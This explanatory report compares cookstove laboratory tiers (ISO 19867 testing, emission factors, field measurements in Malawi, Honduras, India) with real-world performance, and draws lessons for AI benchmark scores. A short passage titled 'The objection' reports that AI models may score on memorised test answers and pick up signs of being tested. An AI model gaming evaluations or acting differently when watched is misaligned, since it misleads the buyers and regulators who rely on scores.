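# Cookstove test tiers, performance in homes, and what the difference warns about AI evaluation scores

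## What is being compared, and why might stoves say anything about AI?

Cookstoves and artificial-intelligence models are often sold with a test score. A laboratory burns fuel in a stove under set conditions and grades qualities such as smoke and efficiency in tiers from 0 (worst) to 5 (best). An AI developer gives a model a fixed set of tasks and publishes the percentage it completes correctly. People who never saw the tests use the results to decide what to buy, fund or allow. In both fields, researchers have found that performance in ordinary use often falls short of the score. Stove researchers started earlier and took measurements in people's kitchens, so their findings may offer warnings for AI evaluation, which has less evidence from ordinary use.

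### Cooking smoke and the improved stove

About two billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population, cook with polluting fuels such as wood, charcoal, dung, crop waste, coal and kerosene. The figure comes from the 2026 edition of *Tracking SDG 7*, a progress report by five international agencies. The World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026) reports its main findings. About 970 million of these people live in sub-Saharan Africa, and the agencies expect the number there to reach one billion by 2027. Worldwide, 56% of rural people have access to clean cooking, compared with 89% of urban people.

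An open fire does not burn its fuel completely, and some of the unburned fuel leaves as smoke. The component most closely tied to disease is PM2.5, airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres across. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), these particles penetrate deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. The smoke also inflames the airways, weakens the immune response and reduces the amount of oxygen the blood can carry. In a badly ventilated home, fine particles can reach 100 times the acceptable level. Women and children breathe the most smoke because they spend the most time near the fire.

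WHO attributes 2.9 million deaths in 2021 to household air pollution, including more than 309,000 among children under five. Heart disease accounts for 32% of the total, stroke for 23%, lower respiratory infections for 21%, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease for 19% and lung cancer for 6%. The World Bank estimates about 3 million deaths a year, State of Global Air gives 2.8 million for 2023, and the IEA's *Clean Cooking in Africa 2026* gives 2.5 million. All these figures depend on statistical models, because a death certificate records the disease but not whether smoke caused it.

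An "improved" stove is designed to burn solid fuel with less waste and smoke than a traditional stove or a three-stone fire, in which the pot rests on three stones over an open flame. The design may enclose the fire so that it burns hotter, bring the pot closer to the heat, blow in air with a fan or carry the smoke out through a chimney. In *Effectiveness of Six Improved Cookstoves in Reducing Household Air Pollution*, Pilishvili, Loo and colleagues (2016) compared six improved stoves with the three-stone fire in 45 households in rural western Kenya. They measured PM2.5 and carbon monoxide in the kitchen and on the person over 48 hours with each stove.

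An "improved" stove is intended to be better, but the name doesn't guarantee any particular result. Phillip, Langevin and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improved cookstoves to reduce household air pollution exposure in sub-Saharan Africa* that many stoves sold under that name lack evidence that they cut pollution or work reliably in the field. Even a stove that does cut pollution can leave the air in a kitchen dangerous. *Proactive prevention*, a review of ways to prevent chronic disease, reports that stove programmes reduce household air pollution by 50 to 90%, but that average levels afterwards remain above those WHO recommends. WHO counts electricity, gas, biogas, alcohol fuels and solar cookers as clean, but counts a wood-burning stove as clean only if it meets an emission target.

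That last condition is one reason stoves need testing. According to the Clean Cooking Alliance's *Clean Cooking Standards*, standard tests benefit consumers comparing products, policymakers writing regulations and tax incentives, manufacturers, and the funders who choose stoves for aid programmes.

### What an AI benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Suppose one has 200 arithmetic problems, such as "Pencils come in boxes of 12. A teacher needs 150 pencils. How many boxes must she buy?" The correct answer is 13. The grader is whatever decides if an answer counts as correct. Here it is a short program that checks for 13 at the end of the model's reply. If the model gets 170 of the 200 problems right, its score is 85%.

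Even this small example contains choices that affect the score. A strict grader might reject "thirteen", while a lax one would give full marks to a model that reached 13 by faulty reasoning. Where answers have no single correct form, as with an essay or a medical explanation, the grader is usually a person or a second AI model, whose judgement also affects the score. The final percentage shows none of these choices. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, says in its definition of a benchmark that researchers treat the test data and the metric as *representing* a task or capability. The 200 problems are meant to represent arithmetic, or perhaps reasoning in general, and someone has to show that they do so adequately.

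Developers run benchmarks throughout the process of building a model because the tests are quick and cheap and show whether the latest change helped. Buyers use them more warily. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners choose between models, found that a low score can stop an organisation from deploying a model, but a high score does not guarantee deployment. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), regulators and developers also use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to release. Governments have also begun to write rules for the tests. In early 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, announced a draft guide to automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments. AI scores and stove ratings thus have much the same kinds of users, few of whom can repeat the tests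 themselves.

### Ideal conditions and ordinary use

Medicine distinguishes efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under ideal, controlled conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in everyday care. *Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) sums up the two as "Can it work?" and "Does it work in practice?" A drug may do well in a hospital trial with exact doses, close supervision and carefully chosen patients. The same drug may have different results in people with several illnesses at once, whose doctors are short of time.

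Nilsen and colleagues trace the difference to the setting, the people who deliver the treatment and the people who receive it. They add that people may behave differently simply because they know researchers are studying them. This matters for stoves, because even a trial in ordinary surroundings can overstate how well they work.

Stove researchers already distinguish efficacy from effectiveness. The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network trial enrolled 3,200 households in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda, and gave half of them a gas stove, continuous fuel deliveries and regular encouragement for 18 months. Staff fitted monitors to the old wood-burning stoves and visited again when the data showed that a family had gone back to using one. Although the trial took place in real homes, the investigators designed it as an efficacy trial, a proof of concept. Close control over delivery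 and use lowers the risk that a good intervention appears to fail only because the fuel ran out or families didn't use the new stove. Checkley, Hossen and colleagues (2022), in *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies*, later asked the investigators to rate the trial from 1, fully controlled, to 5, fully like ordinary life. The 35 who replied gave it an average of 3.2. Efficacy and effectiveness are better thought of as two ends of a scale, and a study's location does not settle where on that scale it falls.

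A laboratory stove test lies beyond the controlled end, since no household takes part, and so does an AI benchmark. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark, which checks a model's outputs against a fixed test set, from a randomised trial, which gives some people access to the AI, withholds it from others and measures what difference it makes to them. A benchmark can establish that a model is able to produce good answers, but finding out whether anyone ends up better off requires separate evidence.

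### The parallel

This report tests the claim that stoves fall short of their grades in ordinary use for the same reason that AI systems fall short of their benchmark scores. A controlled test fixes the operator, the materials and the task, but all three vary in ordinary use.

| | Stove laboratory | Home kitchen | AI benchmark | Ordinary use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | A technician following a protocol | A cook with other things to do | An evaluator who sets the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts | Someone asking in their own words |
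| Materials | Dry, uniform fuel | Whatever fuel is to hand, often damp | Complete, tidy questions | Untidy files and missing details |
| Task | A set sequence of heating water | The family's meals | A problem with a checkable answer | A job whose result somebody has to use |

A simple fire shows how much these conditions can matter. *Testing in the laboratory and in the field*, from the American stove research centre Aprovecho, reports that a carefully tended three-stone fire, sheltered from wind and fed with dry, even sticks of Douglas fir, has a thermal efficiency of 20 to 30%. Thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that ends up in the pot. With damper wood and less shelter, an open fire can fall as low as 5%. That is a four- to sixfold difference with no change in stove design. These are the laboratory's own round figures, not the results of a controlled comparison, but they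 make it plausible that the operator and the fuel can matter as much as the design.

The evidence on AI covers more subjects than the stove evidence, but its methods are looser. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) write that AI often performs worse in real settings than in the laboratory, and hypothesize that unrealistic test scenarios and over-tidy data are partly responsible. They add that the most compelling examples are hard to cite because practitioners describe them at workshops but don't publish them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) assembles 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. Such a collection can show that the problem occurs in several fields, but not how often. *Reality Check* (2025) focuses on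 users, arguing that benchmarks test the model alone and so leave out how people use it and adapt to it.

Transfer is the degree to which a test result holds in ordinary use. The level of a score and the ranking it produces may transfer to different degrees. Suppose an improved stove reaches 40% efficiency in the laboratory and 20% in kitchens, while an open fire reaches 25% and 10%. The stove has lost half its score, but it now beats the fire by a factor of 2 instead of 1.6. A family choosing between them would have chosen correctly from the laboratory figures. A health ministry that needs smoke to fall below a set limit would have more reason to worry about a drop in level. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* makes the same distinction for AI. In its experiment, models scored lower on a fresh, harder test but kept their order. The experiment leaves open whether rankings also hold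 for ordinary users, because it compared one test with another.

Others have already mentioned stoves and AI together. The *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), by Iqbal Dhaliwal, Sam Carter, Attaullah Abbasi and Audrey Lorvo, lists improved cookstoves among earlier technologies that disappointed when their promoters overlooked context, delivery and incentives. The playbook comes from the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. Dhaliwal returned to the example in a podcast, Phillips and Dhaliwal's *How AI can put 20 years of development evidence to work* (2026), and argued that the rapid pace of change makes these problems worse for AI. J-PAL's *Biomass cookstoves to reduce indoor air pollution and fuel use* reports that stoves that did well in the laboratory brought no substantial health gains in several randomised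 trials, including a large one in India.

IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* makes a related argument from public health, without discussing stoves. It recalls oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of salt, sugar and water for treating diarrhoea. The mixture worked but spread slowly because clinicians preferred intravenous drips and mothers wanted something that would stop the diarrhoea. The paper is about how programmes deliver a technology. It does not compare a stove's laboratory tier with a model's benchmark score or ask whether the two mislead in the same way. That narrower comparison is an original argument, and it combines two bodies of evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

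### The objection

A stove cannot learn its test in advance, and it burns the same way whether or not anyone is measuring. An AI model, by contrast, learns from vast amounts of text, which may include the test questions and their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that scores may reflect memorised answers instead of true ability. Developers can also tailor their work to the test on purpose. The opinion article *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, by Chowdhury and Kumar, describes researchers who "train to the test", choose flattering comparisons and adjust prompts until the score rises. Some models can also pick up signs that they are being tested.

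If gaming of this kind explains most of the shortfall in AI, the stove record is of little use for understanding it. The remedy would be better-guarded questions, and a model that did well on problems it could not have seen would also do well in ordinary work. If much of the shortfall arises because the test fixes the operator, materials and task, while all three vary in ordinary use, some of it should remain even when the questions are new and nobody has cheated. Both causes can operate at once, so the dispute is over their relative size. Stove tests can also be gamed by the people who design stoves, test them and sell their claimed savings.

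## How does a laboratory test give a stove its tier?

Laboratories test stoves by heating water instead of cooking food. Water takes the same amount of heat to warm everywhere, so laboratories on different continents can compare results, which would be hard with beans or flatbread. The tester weighs the water and fuel, lights the fire and collects the smoke, then calculates how much heat went into the pot and how much pollution the fire released. These results determine the stove's tiers for efficiency, PM2.5 and carbon monoxide (CO), a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns incompletely. Separate tests determine its tiers for safety and durability.

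### The water boiling test

The older procedure, the water boiling test, has three phases:

1. Cold start. The tester lights a stove that is at room temperature and brings about 5 litres of water to the boil at high power.
2. Hot start. While the stove is still hot, the tester replaces the water with fresh cold water and boils it again. The difference from the first phase shows how much heat the body of the stove absorbs, which can be a lot if it is made of clay or brick.
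3. Simmering. The tester turns the fire down and keeps the water about 3 °C below boiling for 45 minutes.

After each phase the tester weighs what is left of the fuel and the water.

Laboratories vary this sequence. Researchers in Kericho County, Kenya, kept all three phases when they tested a brick stove with a chimney for *Demographic and emission drivers of household air pollution in biomass using communities*. *Influence of Fuel and Technology on Particle Emissions from Biomass Cookstoves* describes a version without the hot start, in which the researchers also sealed a lid on the pot and piped the steam away to keep it out of the smoke. Both are water boiling tests, but a heavy stove would look worse in the second because it never starts warm.

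The test produces measurements, and an International Workshop Agreement sets the tiers, from 0 to 4, for grading them. More than 90 stakeholders unanimously approved the agreement at a meeting in The Hague in February 2012. According to *Quantitative Guidance for Stove Usage and Performance*, it covered fuel efficiency, total emissions, indoor emissions and safety. A US Environmental Protection Agency report on an alcohol stove noted that laboratories were using the agreement while a technical committee worked on full standards (EPA, 2016).

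### The 2018 test and its three firepower levels

That committee belonged to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. In 2018, ISO published a new laboratory test, ISO 19867-1, and a companion report containing new tiers, both under the title *Clean cookstoves and clean cooking solutions*.

The new test replaces boiling and simmering with three levels of firepower, the rate at which a stove releases heat from its fuel. In *Emissions Testing*, a training talk by a technician at Aprovecho, Volpe (2026) explains that the test uses these levels because a stove's performance depends strongly on its firepower. High power is the most the stove can produce, low power is the least, and medium is halfway between them. Each test lasts 30 minutes. The water doesn't have to boil in that time, but the tester must show that the stove can eventually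 bring it to within one degree of boiling, in a separate run if necessary.

The stove stands under a hood that draws in all its smoke. A fan pulls the smoke into a long duct, the dilution tunnel, where it mixes with air. Aprovecho's equipment measures carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, particles, water temperature and airflow every two seconds. Meanwhile, a pump pulls a small sample of the diluted smoke through a separator, which removes particles larger than 2.5 micrometres, and then through a filter, which catches the rest. The technician dries the filter for 24 hours, weighs it five times, then weighs it five more times six hours later to check whether the two sets agree. A very clean stove leaves so little on the filter that the laboratory needs a balance accurate to a millionth of a gram.

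The measurements are precise, but people still make choices that affect them. Volpe says the protocol gives priority to the manufacturer's instructions for using the stove. The manufacturer normally also defines high power, unless data from homes are available. The laboratory picks a pot and fuel like those used where the stove will be sold, and Volpe also counts the operator as an important part of the system. A tier therefore describes a stove together with a particular fuel, pot and way of tending the fire, much as an AI score also reflects the evaluator's set-up. ISO says in its introduction to the test that the results depend as much on how the laboratory carries out the measurements as on the stove and the test method.

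### From measurements to a tier

ISO (2018) defines thermal efficiency as useful energy delivered divided by fuel energy used. Useful energy is the heat that warms the water plus the heat that turns some of it to steam:

thermal efficiency = (m × c × ΔT + e × L) ÷ (f × H)

Here m is the mass of water, c is the heat needed to warm 1 kg of water by 1 °C (4.19 kilojoules), ΔT is the rise in temperature, e is the mass of water that evaporates and L is the heat needed to evaporate 1 kg (about 2,260 kilojoules). In the lower half, f is the mass of fuel burned and H is its energy content per kilogram. For pollution, the tiers use an emission factor:

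emission factor = mass of pollutant released ÷ useful energy delivered

Dividing by useful energy lets testers compare a large stove with a small one. It also means that an inefficient stove scores badly on smoke, because it has to burn more fuel for each megajoule that reaches the pot.

ISO's 2018 limits are as follows.

| Tier | PM2.5 (milligrams per megajoule delivered) | CO (grams per megajoule delivered) | Thermal efficiency (%) |
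|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst) | over 1,030 | over 18.3 | under 10 |
| 1 | over 481, up to 1,030 | over 11.5, up to 18.3 | 10 to just under 20 |
| 2 | over 218, up to 481 | over 7.2, up to 11.5 | 20 to just under 30 |
| 3 | over 62, up to 218 | over 4.4, up to 7.2 | 30 to just under 40 |
| 4 | over 5, up to 62 | over 3.0, up to 4.4 | 40 to just under 50 |
| 5 (best) | 5 or less | 3.0 or less | 50 or more |

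Suppose a stove heats 5 kg of water by 75 °C and evaporates 0.3 kg of it. Heating the water takes 5 × 4.19 × 75 kilojoules, or about 1.57 megajoules (MJ), and evaporation takes another 0.68 MJ, about 2.25 MJ in total. If the stove burns 0.4 kg of wood at 18 MJ/kg, the fuel supplies 7.2 MJ and the efficiency is 2.25 ÷ 7.2, or 31%. If the filter and airflow readings show that the fire released 400 mg of PM2.5, the emission factor is 400 ÷ 2.25, or 178 mg/MJ. Both results fall in Tier 3.

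Nearly a third of the "useful" energy in this example went into steam. The formula counts all of that energy, although extra steam does little to help a cook simmering beans. Counting only the heat that warmed the water would give an efficiency of 22%, which is Tier 2.

A real grade needs repeated tests at all three firepower levels. ISO's *Fourneaux et foyers de cuisson propres* (2018), the French edition of the targets, recommends a simple average of the three levels unless there are field data to support a weighted one. A household that cooks mostly on a low fire may get a different result from the average. The tier depends on the unfavourable end of a 90% confidence interval, a range that allows for variation between repeated tests. This is the lower end for efficiency and the upper end for pollution. In ISO's example, a stove averages 33.7% with an interval from 31.9% to 35.5%, so the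 laboratory grades it on 31.9%. With an interval of that width, the 31% stove above would drop to Tier 2. The interval covers only variation in the laboratory, not the effects of damp wood or a busy cook.

ISO asks laboratories to report efficiency both with and without credit for the energy in leftover charcoal, because some households burn it the next day and others throw it away. The stove in the illustration scores 36.8% with the credit, which is the right figure if the household burns the charcoal, and 33.7% without it.

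ISO also asks for each tier to be reported separately. One of its examples is a stove that emits 336 mg of PM2.5 and 0.9 g of CO per megajoule, which puts it in Tier 2 for particles and Tier 5 for CO. Advertising it as a "Tier 5 stove" would be badly misleading about its smoke, since the Tier 5 rating is for CO.

Tier 0 is supposed to represent typical open fires, but a carefully tended one in a laboratory can evidently do better. Aprovecho Research Center's *Moving Forward* reports that a three-stone fire under the ISO test emitted an average of 943 mg of PM2.5 (misprinted there as grams) and 15.5 g of CO per megajoule. Both averages fall in Tier 1, though the upper end of the confidence interval could put the PM2.5 result in Tier 0. Aprovecho also reports an efficiency of 20 to 30% for a carefully tended open fire, which would generally earn Tier 2.

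### How the pollution limits relate to health

The efficiency limits are ten percentage points apart. The pollution limits are less evenly spaced because ISO derived them from a model that links a stove's emissions to kitchen air quality, and air quality to the risk of disease.

The simplest model of this kind treats the kitchen as a box in which smoke mixes evenly with the air. The average concentration is then the smoke released each day divided by the volume of air that passes through. If a family needs 12 MJ of useful heat a day, the stove from the worked example releases about 2,100 mg of PM2.5. If the kitchen holds 30 cubic metres and its air changes 21 times an hour, about 15,000 cubic metres pass through it daily, so the stove adds an average of about 140 micrograms per cubic metre. The target in WHO's 2014 guidelines for household fuel burning is a yearly average of 10, with an interim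 target of 35. A stove at the Tier 5 limit would add about 4. The family and kitchen size are invented, but the calculation shows why a Tier 3 stove may cut smoke a great deal and still leave the air unhealthy.

The second step uses an exposure-response curve, which combines studies of household smoke, outdoor pollution and tobacco smoke to estimate the risk of disease at each concentration. ISO's model draws on such a curve for acute lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia. The curve rises steeply at low concentrations and flattens at high ones, which probably explains why the lower tiers are so wide. Tier 4 spans 57 mg/MJ, while Tier 1 spans 549. A stove would stay in Tier 1 even if a designer halved its smoke from 1,000 to 500 mg/MJ.

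Ventilation matters as much as the stove in this calculation. Aprovecho Research Center's *Using Air Changes to Meet ISO PM2.5 Performance Targets* gives 21 air changes an hour as the default. Doubling that rate halves the concentration, so a stove can emit twice as much for the same air quality. Aprovecho puts the Tier 4 limit at about 124 mg/MJ for a kitchen with half-height walls, which gets about 42 changes an hour, and at about 248 mg/MJ for cooking outdoors, with about 84 changes. The stove in the worked example emits 178 mg/MJ, so it would move from Tier 3 to Tier 4 if the family used it outdoors. ISO provides alternative limits for better and worse ventilation, but the tier on a label normally assumes the default kitchen.

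If a stove has a chimney, ISO counts only the smoke that leaks into the room, so the tier does not reflect what the chimney releases into the neighbourhood. The limits also apply to each megajoule delivered, so they do not cap total emissions. If the stove in the worked example burns its 0.4 kg of wood in 30 minutes, it has a firepower of 4 kilowatts and emits about 13 mg of PM2.5 a minute. A stove with twice the power and the same emission factor would get the same tier but emit 27 mg a minute. For this reason, ISO restricts the emission targets to household stoves of up to 10 kilowatts.

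The health model is also the reason for the extra tier. The best grade under the 2012 agreement was Tier 4. The 2018 scale added Tier 5, whose emission limits align with WHO's guidelines, according to the Clean Cooking Alliance's *Voluntary Performance Targets*. The new scale also covers durability. ISO withdrew the 2012 agreement, but stoves graded under it did not automatically get new tiers. The Alliance says that results from other test protocols cannot be mapped onto the 2018 scale, so an old Tier 4 and a new Tier 4 are different grades. The tiers may change meaning again, because a second edition of the test, ISO's *Clean cookstoves and clean cooking solutions*, is now in draft.

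### What the standards warn about

Stove testers have long acknowledged the limits of their results. In 1985, international standards for testing wood stoves said that their laboratory test "does not necessarily correlate to actual stove performance" when people cook food. Aprovecho Research Center's *Lab Tests* quotes this passage and criticizes the use of laboratory data to predict how stoves perform in homes, despite decades of similar warnings. EPA's 2016 report on the alcohol stove also said that field results may vary if the fuel is different or the user doesn't operate the stove as intended.

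The 2018 targets contain a stronger warning. The introduction to the English edition, ISO's *Clean cookstoves and clean cooking solutions* (2018), states that "field performance is often worse than laboratory-based performance". It attributes the difference to test protocols that do not match actual conditions, variations in fuel such as damp wood, wear on the stove and user behaviour. A buyer should therefore expect the tier to be too high more often than too low, though measurements in homes are needed to show by how much.

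ISO also advises against using the targets alone to choose which stoves to promote. The tiers don't show whether a stove is affordable, suits local cooking or appeals to users. For performance in homes, ISO refers readers to a separate field-testing standard, which ISO (2019) published a year later. That standard covers the whole cooking system, including the kitchen, its ventilation and the people who use it.

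Buyers can easily miss these cautions. *Which Biomass Stove(s) Capable of Reducing Household Air Pollution Are Available* describes the Clean Cooking Alliance's database, the Clean Cooking Catalog, which lists 500 stoves and 775 separate tests. All the tests come from laboratories, and the database has no data on whether users are satisfied. A buyer can sort the stoves by tier, but would need other studies to learn how they perform in kitchens.

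### Comparing designs under equal conditions

A controlled test is still the best way to tell whether one design burns better than another, because the fuel, task and operator can stay the same. For *Mutagenicity and Pollutant Emission Factors of Solid-Fuel Cookstoves*, researchers burned red oak with 6% moisture in a three-stone fire, a natural-draft stove and a forced-draft stove, which has a fan to blow air into the fire. They used the same pot and sequence of boiling and simmering each time, and ran a propane stove for reference.

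Even here, the researchers used different lengths of wood. They fed the forced-draft stove 10 cm sticks and the other two wood fires 36 cm sticks, following the manufacturers' recommendations and typical practice. They described the experiment as a comparison of systems, each made up of a stove, a fuel and an operating procedure. Testing them this way gives each design a fair chance to perform well, but a family that buys the forced-draft stove will get the measured performance only if someone cuts the wood that short.

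Designers can use laboratory tests to see whether a new air inlet or a narrower gap around the pot helps, without waiting months for a household trial. ISO gives this as a reason to keep testing in laboratories, since the results can guide better designs, which may then perform better in homes. The choice of protocol also seems to affect the ranking of stoves less than it affects their exact tiers. Champion, Hays and colleagues (2021), in *Cookstove Emissions and Performance Evaluation Using a New ISO Protocol*, found that the ISO test and the water boiling test ranked stoves similarly, although charcoal and bottled gas reached higher PM2.5 tiers under the ISO test.

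## How much more smoke do stoves make in homes, and why?

Wood-burning stoves typically emit two to five times as many particles per kilogram of wood in people's homes as in a water boiling test. *In-Use Emissions and Estimated Impacts of Traditional, Natural- and Forced-Draft Cookstoves* (Wathore, Mortimer and Grieshop, 2017) gives this range from earlier research, and its own results from Malawi lie towards the upper end. A more recent review, summarised by the research institute SEI, also found consistently higher emissions in homes. Much of the extra smoke comes from short periods when the wood burns badly, such as when the cook lights the fire, adds fuel or leaves a log to smoulder. Most new stoves are still cleaner than the fires they replace, but the improvement is smaller than in laboratory tests.

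### Measuring smoke in a working kitchen

A laboratory hood would get in the way in a family's kitchen, so researchers sample the rising smoke instead. Wathore and colleagues placed a six-armed steel probe 1 to 1.5 metres above the stove. The probe fed portable, battery-powered instruments that measured CO and carbon dioxide every two seconds and collected particles on filters. The team also sampled the background air for 5 to 10 minutes before or after cooking so they could subtract pollution that was already there.

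Because the probe catches only part of the smoke, researchers have to work out how much wood produced the sample. They do this with the carbon-balance method. About half the weight of dry wood is carbon, and nearly all of that carbon leaves the fire as carbon dioxide or CO. This gives:

particles per kg of wood = (particles in the sample ÷ carbon in the sample's CO₂ and CO) × carbon in 1 kg of wood

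Suppose the sample contains 8 milligrams of particles and 500 milligrams of carbon. A kilogram of dry wood contains 500 grams of carbon, a thousand times as much, so burning a kilogram released 8 grams of particles. If a draught had diluted the smoke by half, the sample would have contained 4 milligrams of particles and 250 milligrams of carbon, and the result would still be 8 grams per kilogram.

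The result is an emission factor per kilogram of fuel. Researchers also weigh the wood before and after the meal to calculate the emission rate, which is the amount released per minute of cooking. Wathore and colleagues could not weigh the charcoal in the stove before and after cooking, so they allowed for a 20% error in the amount of wood burned. They estimated an average uncertainty of 15% in their particle emission factors, which is far too little to explain a severalfold difference.

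These measurements do not show how much heat reached the pot, because ordinary cooking, such as making tortillas, is unsuitable for measuring heat transfer (Roden, Bond and colleagues, 2008, *Laboratory and field investigations of particulate and carbon monoxide emissions*). Laboratory tiers are based on pollution per megajoule of useful heat, so a field result per kilogram of wood cannot be converted directly into a tier. If a stove is also less efficient at home, the comparison per kilogram understates how much worse it performs on the tier scale.

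Measuring can also disturb the cooking. When a stove in Honduras was already alight, Roden's team had the cook put out the fire, remove the coals and relight it 30 to 45 minutes later. Lighting a fire produces a lot of smoke, so this may have raised the smoke measurements for families who normally keep one going. For *In-use emissions from biomass and LPG stoves* (2021), Islam, Wathore and colleagues attempted 253 tests in Indian homes. They often left the instruments unattended to avoid interfering, so they could not always tell what had caused an unusual reading.

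### Forced-draft stoves in Malawi

Wathore and colleagues measured 45 cooking sessions in 22 rural households in September and October 2015. People cooked their usual food, such as maize porridge, rice, vegetables and meat, and also heated water for bathing. The sessions lasted from 19 minutes to nearly four hours. Some households used three-stone fires or simple mud stoves. Others used a locally made clay stove that cost $1 or $2, or a forced-draft stove (the Philips or the ACE-1) that cost about $90.

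The Philips was the cleanest of the four types. It emitted 4.1 grams of PM2.5 per kilogram of wood, 47% less than the 7.8 grams from traditional fires, and 45% less CO. (The abstract swaps these two percentages.) The ACE-1 reduced CO by a similar amount, but neither it nor the clay stove emitted significantly fewer particles per kilogram than a traditional fire. The Philips also burned about half as much wood per hour as a traditional fire, so its emission rates for both pollutants were 70% lower.

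The Philips performed better in laboratory tests, where its particle emission factor was 80% below its average in homes in Malawi. Per kilogram of wood, it emitted about five times as many particles in homes as in the laboratory, and nearly three times as much CO. Traditional fires were also dirtier in homes, with particle emissions about 3.7 times those in laboratory tests.

The team then estimated what mass of particles a user would inhale each day, assuming 1.3 grams for every kilogram emitted. For the Philips, the estimate was 8.6 times as high as one based on laboratory data. This ratio can differ from the fivefold difference in emission factors because it also depends on fuel use and is based on laboratory data from an earlier analysis.

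Even so, the Philips would reduce a user's intake by about 75% compared with a traditional fire. The estimated risk of dying from heart disease would fall much less, from 2.2 to 1.9 times that of someone breathing clean air, because additional smoke adds less risk when concentrations are already high. Both figures assume the family cooks only on the new stove, which is unusual. The researchers worked in the dry season, so they could not show how the stoves perform with wetter wood.

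*Emissions Measurements from Household Solid Fuel Use in Haryana, India* (Weltman, Edwards and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar difference for the same Philips model. In seven tests in four Indian homes, the stove emitted 2.4 to 9 times as many particles per kilogram of wood as in laboratory tests. The ratio depended on which phase of the laboratory's water boiling test they compared it with and whether the laboratory had burned wet or dry wood. Seven tests are too few to establish the size of the difference, but they make it unlikely that the shortfall in Malawi was limited to those households.

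### Results from other countries

Roden and colleagues had found similar results with simpler stoves. They ran 55 tests in Honduran homes over three summers and 14 in a laboratory, using the same portable instruments in both places. The stoves emitted an average of 6.1 grams of particles per kilogram of wood in homes and 1.5 in the laboratory, a fourfold difference. The choice of stoves could explain part of this difference, since the laboratory group included clean-burning fan stoves and the home group didn't. Among only the more similar types, the averages were 6.6 and 1.8 grams, still a ratio of 3.7.

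For the Tier 3 stove in the earlier worked example, a fourfold rise would take PM2.5 from 178 to 712 mg/MJ, which is Tier 1.

The Honduran stoves were still an improvement. The team tested five homes before and after the family replaced a traditional stove with an improved one that had a chimney. Particle emissions per kilogram of wood fell in all five, by more than 70% on average.

*In-Home Emissions Performance of Cookstoves in Asia and Africa* (Johnson, Garland and colleagues, 2019) brings together eight field studies from Benin, India, Kenya, Uganda and Vietnam, covering 16 combinations of stove and fuel. Almost all the new stoves had lower emission rates than the old ones, by 24 to 87% for PM2.5 and 25 to 80% for CO. The number of tests ranged from five, for three-stone fires in Uganda, to 39, for a charcoal stove in Benin. Each study covered a single season in one or two communities,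 so the averages may not represent a whole country.

The improvements often weren't large enough to move a stove into a better tier. All the traditional stoves and nearly all the natural-draft biomass stoves, which have no fan, fell in Tier 0. The main exception was the Jikokoa, a Kenyan charcoal stove, which reached Tier 2 for PM2.5 and Tier 1 for CO. Forced-draft stoves generally reached Tier 1 or better, and bottled gas reached Tier 5 for both pollutants.

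Johnson and colleagues caution that these tiers are only illustrative, because the households cooked whatever they liked with their own fuel and pots instead of following ISO's test. The tiers show roughly how clean the stoves were, but a Tier 0 result in a home does not prove that a laboratory gave the stove the wrong tier.

Seven of the paper's authors had helped to develop or promote stoves in the study. They arranged access to homes and checked information about their products, but did not help analyse the data. The researchers chose stoves that had done well in earlier laboratory tests, so the results give little information about the many weaker products on sale.

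The order of the broad stove types was more consistent between laboratories and homes than their emission levels were. In both settings, traditional wood stoves burned their fuel least completely, followed by simple improved wood stoves, forced-draft stoves, and gas stoves. Individual products are harder to rank. In their Indian study, Islam and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the improved wood stoves, though they tested some models only three or four times.

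### Lighting, reloading and burning out

Hot wood gives off vapours, and flames destroy most of them if there is enough heat and air. When the fire is too cool or short of air, some vapours escape and condense into smoke. This is most likely just after lighting, when the wood is heating up but the flames are still weak.

In Honduran homes, stoves produced two to three times their average level of smoke in the first five minutes, although the fire was burning wood at only about half its average rate. In one typical test, half the smoke came during 10% of the cooking time. Laboratory fires were also smokier at the start, so lighting alone cannot explain the difference between homes and laboratories. But the technicians had dry, thin kindling, which caught faster and soon gave them a steady fire.

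Cooks often have to reload a stove with fuel before a meal is ready, but laboratory tests don't always require it. In *The impact of cookstove operation on PM2.5 and CO emissions*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 16 home tests of a semi-gasifier stove with three laboratory tests without reloading. A semi-gasifier heats solid fuel until it releases gases, then burns the gases above the fuel. Particle emissions were over 70% lower in those laboratory tests. In homes, lighting accounted for 58% of the particles and reloading for 29%, though both shares varied widely between meals. Reloading lowered the stove's rating by at least one tier in both settings.

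*The effects of modified operation on emissions* (Parsons, Tanner and colleagues, 2022) tested such mistakes on the Mimi Moto, a forced-draft stove that burns wood pellets and had done well in homes in Rwanda. Lighting it with wood chips and sawdust instead of kerosene increased particle emissions 5.6 times and moved the average from Tier 4 to Tier 3. The team also refilled the stove to the top with partly burned pellets, as some Rwandan users did despite instructions. This blocked the holes that supply air to the flames, and the stove emitted 1.8 times as many particles and nearly ten times as much CO as in normal operation.

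At the end of a fire, once the pellets have released their gases, the remaining charcoal produces little smoke but a lot of CO. In Parsons's experiment, the stove emitted about 31 times as much CO per minute while the charcoal burned out as it had while the pellets were burning. Leaving the fan on made this worse, probably because the air cooled the charcoal and slowed the conversion of CO to carbon dioxide.

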